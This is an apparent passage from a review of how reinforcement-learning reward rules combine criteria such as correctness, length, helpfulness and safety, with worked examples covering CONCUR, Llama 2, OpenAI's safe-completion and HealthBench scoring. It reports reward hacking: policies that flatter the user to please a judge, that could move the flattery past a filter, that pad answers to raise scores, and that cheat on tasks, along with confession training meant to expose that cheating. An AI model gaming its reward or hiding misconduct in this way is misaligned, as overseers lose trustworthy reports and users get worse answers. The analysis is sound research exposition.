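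CONCUR changes the standardized secondary scores as little as possible while ensuring that an answer with a higher primary reward never gets a lower secondary score, and that all answers with the maximum primary reward get the same secondary score. Suppose three answers have primary rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and length scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 1. Their standardized length scores are 0.13, −1.06 and 0.93. The first two are in the wrong order, so CONCUR replaces both with their average, −0.46, and leaves the third unchanged.

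The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall figure is the average over 15 benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.6 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 54.7 |
| GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| CONCUR, default version | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 |

The overall gain over GDPO was more than four points on all three models tested. The two conditions helped with different tasks. The first condition alone raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model, and adding the second raised mathematics scores by at least 6.6 points more.

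Changing the weights did not achieve the same result. Setting every gated reward's weight to zero raised this model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Halving the weights helped mathematics much less than zeroing them, and left the overall score below CONCUR's on every model. A single weight per reward cannot make length count when a right answer is compared with a wrong one but not when two right answers are compared.

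Leng and colleagues tested only one mixture of tasks, and four of its five gated rewards concerned length. The writing gains over GDPO were smaller under a second judge. On the third model, OLMo-3-7B, removing the gated rewards still gave better results in mathematics and code. The second condition also has a drawback for a designer who wants short answers, because two correct solutions earn the same reward however long they are. Correct mathematics answers did worse on length under CONCUR than under GDPO. Liu and colleagues' gate, by contrast, still rewards the shorter of two correct answers.

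### Constraints that set the weights

A designer can also specify the required result and let the algorithm find the weight. Constrained reinforcement learning does this by maximizing one reward while holding another to a required level. Suppose 90% of answers must stay within the length limit. The algorithm raises the weight on length, called a Lagrange multiplier, when fewer than 90% of answers meet the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when more than 90% do. If each step changes the weight by half the difference from 90%, a share of 70% adds 0.1 to the weight.

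In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to rewards made of several learned models. Each model is a proxy for people's judgements, and past some point a higher score goes with worse human ratings. The researchers found that these points depend on how the component models correlate, so a designer cannot safely set each threshold in isolation. Their method keeps each component from passing the point where it stops being useful, whereas a fixed weight rewards an improvement beyond that point as much as one below it. The method needs these thresholds, and the researchers proposed a way to search for them during a single training run.

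Later work applies constraints in current training methods. Leng and colleagues cite *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and colleagues, 2026) and *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti and colleagues, 2026), which uses constraints to improve spatial reasoning about images. Liu and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harmlessness and adjusts the balance between them during training.

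A constraint on an average still lets a policy offset long answers to some prompts with short answers to others. For example, a policy could keep 90% of its answers short by giving up on the hardest problems and using its few long answers on moderate ones. CONCUR and the gates act on individual answers, so they can prevent such trades, but they can't guarantee any particular share of short answers.

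### Leaving out criteria at random

Omitting criteria at random, as *Rubric Dropout* does, does not necessarily change which answers a weighted sum favours on average. Take answers A and B from the first section, where A missed only the diagnosis and B missed only two of the easy criteria. Suppose that each time an answer is scored, one of the five criteria is omitted at random and the other four are averaged.

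| Omitted criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plain explanation, or follow-up test | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rest and fluids, or when to come back | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average over all five cases | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The averages equal the scores on the full list, and B never scores higher than A. As with secret weights, a policy trained on average reward has no reason to hedge. Random omission could help only by making a narrow trick earn reward less reliably from one step to the next, which might slow a policy that is learning to exploit the judge on one criterion. It would not correct a rule that ranks A above B.

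### One group of answers under each rule

A weight, a gate and a normalization rule change different parts of the training signal. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a hard problem: one is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long. The table shows each answer's advantage, before any rescaling across the batch.

| Rule | Correct, too long | Wrong, short (each) | Wrong, too long |
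|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, length weight 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| Sum, length weight 0.25 | +1.44 | −0.29 | −0.87 |
| Length counts only if correct | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Each reward normalized first, weight 1 | +0.63 | +0.37 | −1.37 |

With equal weights, the sum encourages the short wrong answers as strongly as the correct one. Normalizing each reward before adding them puts the correct answer slightly ahead, because correct answers are rarer in this group than short ones. A lower weight on brevity discourages the short wrong answers, but less than the long wrong one; only the gate gives all the wrong answers the same reward.

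Suppose the first answer is wrong too. The sum gives the two short answers +0.87 and the two long ones −0.87, whether the weight is 1 or 0.25, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers. Normalizing each reward first gives the same values multiplied by the weight, so a lower weight reduces the push toward short answers relative to other prompts in the batch. The gate gives all four answers zero, so the policy learns nothing about the problem, but it also isn't pushed toward short answers and can keep reasoning at length until one of its attempts succeeds.

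## What developers disclose about their own reward rules

Some developers of released models publish their reward formula, some describe its parts without the weights, and some disclose neither. The more candid developers also report how a model gamed the reward and what they changed in response. But developers rarely train the same model under different rules, so their reports can seldom show what effect another rule would have had.

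### From a safety cut-off to a product

Meta published an early rule of this kind for Llama 2 in 2023. It trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. The policy received the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer. Otherwise, it received the helpfulness score.

OpenAI replaced its own earlier approach with a simpler formula for GPT-5. Its previous models, such as o3, had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model o3 answered the one phrased as a technical calculation and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's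 new method, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead of the user's intent. On each safety-related prompt,

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets 1 for safety, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a minor violation gets something in between. A minor violation therefore reduces the credit an answer gets for helpfulness, and a severe or definite one removes it. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

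Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a model to answer this question only in broad terms. The table shows how four possible answers score under several rules. The two cut-off columns use Llama 2's rule for untagged prompts, first with Meta's cut-off and then with a higher one. The last column uses Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product | Cut-off at 0.15 | Cut-off at 0.6 | Safety score only |
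|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline, with some usable detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The average, an equally weighted sum, scores full instructions for stealing a car almost as high as a bare refusal. The product and the cut-off at 0.15 both score the instructions zero, but the cut-off ranks the borderline answer first, because extra safety doesn't raise the reward once an answer passes the cut-off. The safety score alone ranks the overview and the bare refusal equally, so training a policy on it doesn't reward usefulness.

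The product is sometimes more lenient than the average because it gives an unhelpful refusal so little reward. It prefers the borderline answer to the bare refusal whenever the borderline answer's safety score is above about 0.11, while the average does so only above 0.2. Credit for indirect help is therefore important. A refusal that scored 0.5 for helpfulness because it explained itself and suggested ways to protect a car would earn 0.50 under the product and beat the borderline answer.

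### What OpenAI's comparison can show

OpenAI trained two versions of a model for this study. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data, and differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those of the refusal-trained version.

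That last gain is partly built into the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will score higher almost by definition. Human reviewers provide a better check, because they saw neither OpenAI's policy nor the models' names. On 2,000 prompts, they judged the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's.

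The remaining failures also became less serious. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of the released GPT-5 model's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A graded safety score should encourage this change because it penalizes minor violations less than severe ones. However, GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

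Even the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to choose between a direct answer, a restricted one and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues do not report a version trained on the sum of the same scores, so the gains could have come mostly from the examples or from the credit for indirect help.

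### Vetoes, saturation and self-praise

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate rule, which researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University used to train Rubicon-preview, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The rule starts from a weighted sum of scores and modifies it in several ways. The most drastic modification is a veto, under which failing one critical criterion can cancel the reward for all the others. The paper describes these modifications in words, without formulas or settings.

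*CARE* (2026), a training method that adds criteria against reward hacking, writes a veto as

reward = rubric score × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ,

where each v is 1 if the answer passes that veto criterion and 0 if it fails. The rule is therefore all-or-none for the veto criteria and compensatory for the rest. Like any all-or-none rule, it is vulnerable to false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also use saturation, which reduces the reward for further improvement on a criterion once its score is high. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 and 0.4 on two criteria and another scores 0.7 on both. A plain sum gives each answer 1.4. If the part of a score above 0.7 counts only half, the uneven answer gets 1.25 and the balanced one still gets 1.4. The UK's payment scheme for general practices goes further and pays nothing for improvement above its upper thresholds.

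Huang and colleagues added the veto because the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. They went through answers with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring tricks and wrote a filter against two of them: praising the user's question at the start, and praising the answer itself. In later runs, any answer the filter caught scored zero, whatever its other merits. The researchers report that training became more stable and could run for longer.

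The filter's public instructions show how narrow such a defence can be. The filter checks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, so a policy could evade it by moving the compliment to the second. A good answer that opens with "This is a great question" loses its entire reward.

He and colleagues needed no separate veto against self-praise, because under their all-or-none reward every criterion is already one.

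Huang and colleagues also found a conflict between types of training that a better formula might not have solved. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered the model's scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each. Training only on instructions lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They expected combining all the rubrics in one run to worsen the conflict, so they trained on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards. They call this a pragmatic measure, not a definitive solution.

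The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than its starting model across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence, judging and following instructions, although it scored 1.9 points lower on one of the instruction-following tests. The researchers don't report a run that used the same rubrics with a plain weighted sum. The gain is therefore evidence for the whole procedure, including the choice of data and the order of training, but is little evidence for vetoes or saturation in particular.

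### Temporary rewards and separate rewards

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used a weighted sum that changes during training. Its Kimi K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a model that splits a task among several copies working at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks.

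The second term rewards a gain in speed over working alone, and the third rewards getting every copy to finish. Both encourage the orchestrator to try dividing the work, which it might otherwise never learn to do. But if both terms stayed in place, it could also learn to start needless copies. Moonshot therefore reduces their weights to zero during training, so that only the task result counts by the end.

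If both weights start at 0.2 and each term runs from 0 to 1, an orchestrator that divides the work well but fails the task can earn 0.4 early in training and nothing at the end. Reducing the weights all the way to zero may matter, because under a method such as GRPO even a tiny weight can determine the whole update when every attempt in a group fails. Moonshot has not published enough about its algorithm, data and comparison runs for outsiders to reproduce the method and check how much reducing the weights contributed.

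OpenAI has also experimented with keeping one criterion, honesty about the model's own conduct, out of the main reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes this work, in which a model answers and then writes a separate confession about its conduct. The confession is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to admit misbehaviour.

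Separate rewards for the task and for honesty could give a model a reason to confess. Suppose a model earns 1 by cheating on a task without the judge noticing. If a single reward covered both parts, and an admission cut the task score to zero but earned 0.5 for honesty, the model would earn 1 by staying silent and 0.5 by confessing. With separate rewards, the task score stays at 1 and the confession earns credit only if it is true, so the model does better by confessing truthfully. But it still gains from cheating, because confessing doesn't lower the task score. The separation makes misconduct easier to detect, but the developer has to discourage it by other means. *Split Personality Training* also points out that both rewards train the same network, so training for honesty could in theory still affect how the model does its tasks.

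### How HealthBench adds points and penalties

OpenAI has been more open about how it scores health answers than about how it trains on them. It developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains in its account of the official method. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalize something it should not. The score for one conversation is

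(points earned − penalties) ÷ total positive points available.

A conversation about chest pain might have four criteria: telling the user to call an ambulance (+10), asking what medicines they currently take (+6), explaining the possible causes (+4) and suggesting that they wait until morning (−8).

| What the answer does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an ambulance and explains causes | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |
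| Meets all three positive criteria but also suggests waiting | (20 − 8) ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Explains causes and suggests waiting | (4 − 8) ÷ 20 | −20% |

The second answer contradicts itself on the most important point but still scores 60%, because points earned on other criteria can offset a penalty when scores are added together. It would score zero under a rule that gives no credit to any answer containing dangerous advice.

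HealthBench then averages the scores over all conversations, giving each conversation equal weight however many criteria it has. It limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 100%, so a very bad answer can score below zero and pull the average down. The weighted sum used for training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits each answer's reward to between 0 and 1. Answers scoring −20% and −60% both get a reward of 0, so the policy gets no signal that the second is worse.

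### Why OpenAI adjusts for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its HealthBench score by writing more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that developers can use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful. OpenAI now adjusts its published scores for length, based on the effect it estimated by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, subtracts 2.99 points on the main benchmark for each additional 500 characters, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

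| Model | Average length (characters) | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. It also weakens the apparent decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 on this test. GPT-5.5's original score is 4.7 points lower than GPT-5's, but their adjusted scores are only 1.2 points apart.

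The length penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on a harder subset of the benchmark, 1.47 on a version for clinicians and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Models already score about 95% on the Consensus version, so a longer answer can raise the score very little.

A fixed penalty per character is a crude correction because it penalizes a useful paragraph as much as padding, although OpenAI notes that longer answers can be better when they add valuable information. For very long answers, the penalty can also exceed the score itself. The smaller medical policy trained on a weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote answers averaging 11,700 characters, so it would lose 58 points from a coverage score of 32. Using the adjusted score as a training reward would also reward brevity without any gate. Cutting an answer from 2,000 characters to 1,000 would add 6 points, enough to offset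 the loss of some advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applies the same adjustment to a model that writes shorter answers, which raises the score from 50.9 to 51.4.

### What recent reports leave out

DeepSeek disclosed the equal weights in DeepSeek-R1's reward, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more complicated system in less detail. The company first used GRPO to train separate specialist models for different domains. It then used distillation, in which a model learns by imitating other models, in place of a reinforcement learning stage that had mixed several kinds of task. This avoids combining the rewards for every domain in one run, but each specialist still needs a rule for its own criteria.

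DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, the model being trained judges each answer using rubrics. The report's description of this judge gives no formula for turning a rubric into a reward. The report also doesn't give the size of the length penalties, which differ between the model's three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but outsiders have reason to want more evidence, because in the medical experiments described earlier, a judge related to the training judge detected much less of the damage than an unrelated one did.

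Yuan and colleagues write that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They interpret this as implicitly balancing the two criteria. Their description leaves unclear whether training ranked a helpful answer that slightly broke policy above or below a compliant but useless one, which is the case where a sum, a product and a cut-off give different rankings.

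OpenAI's cards for its GPT-5.5 models also don't give the reward rule. The training section for GPT-5.5 says that reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes, but it doesn't describe the rewards. The training section for GPT-5.5 Instant covers only the data.

OpenAI trained its coding agents to undo their own changes to a set of files while protecting the user's work, and the GPT-5.5 card reports the two criteria separately. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the rate of perfectly undoing changes rose from 18% to 52%, while the rate of preserving the user's work rose only from 53% to 57%. Outsiders can infer little about the reason for this difference without knowing the reward rule. OpenAI may have given the first criterion more weight, or the second may have been harder to learn.
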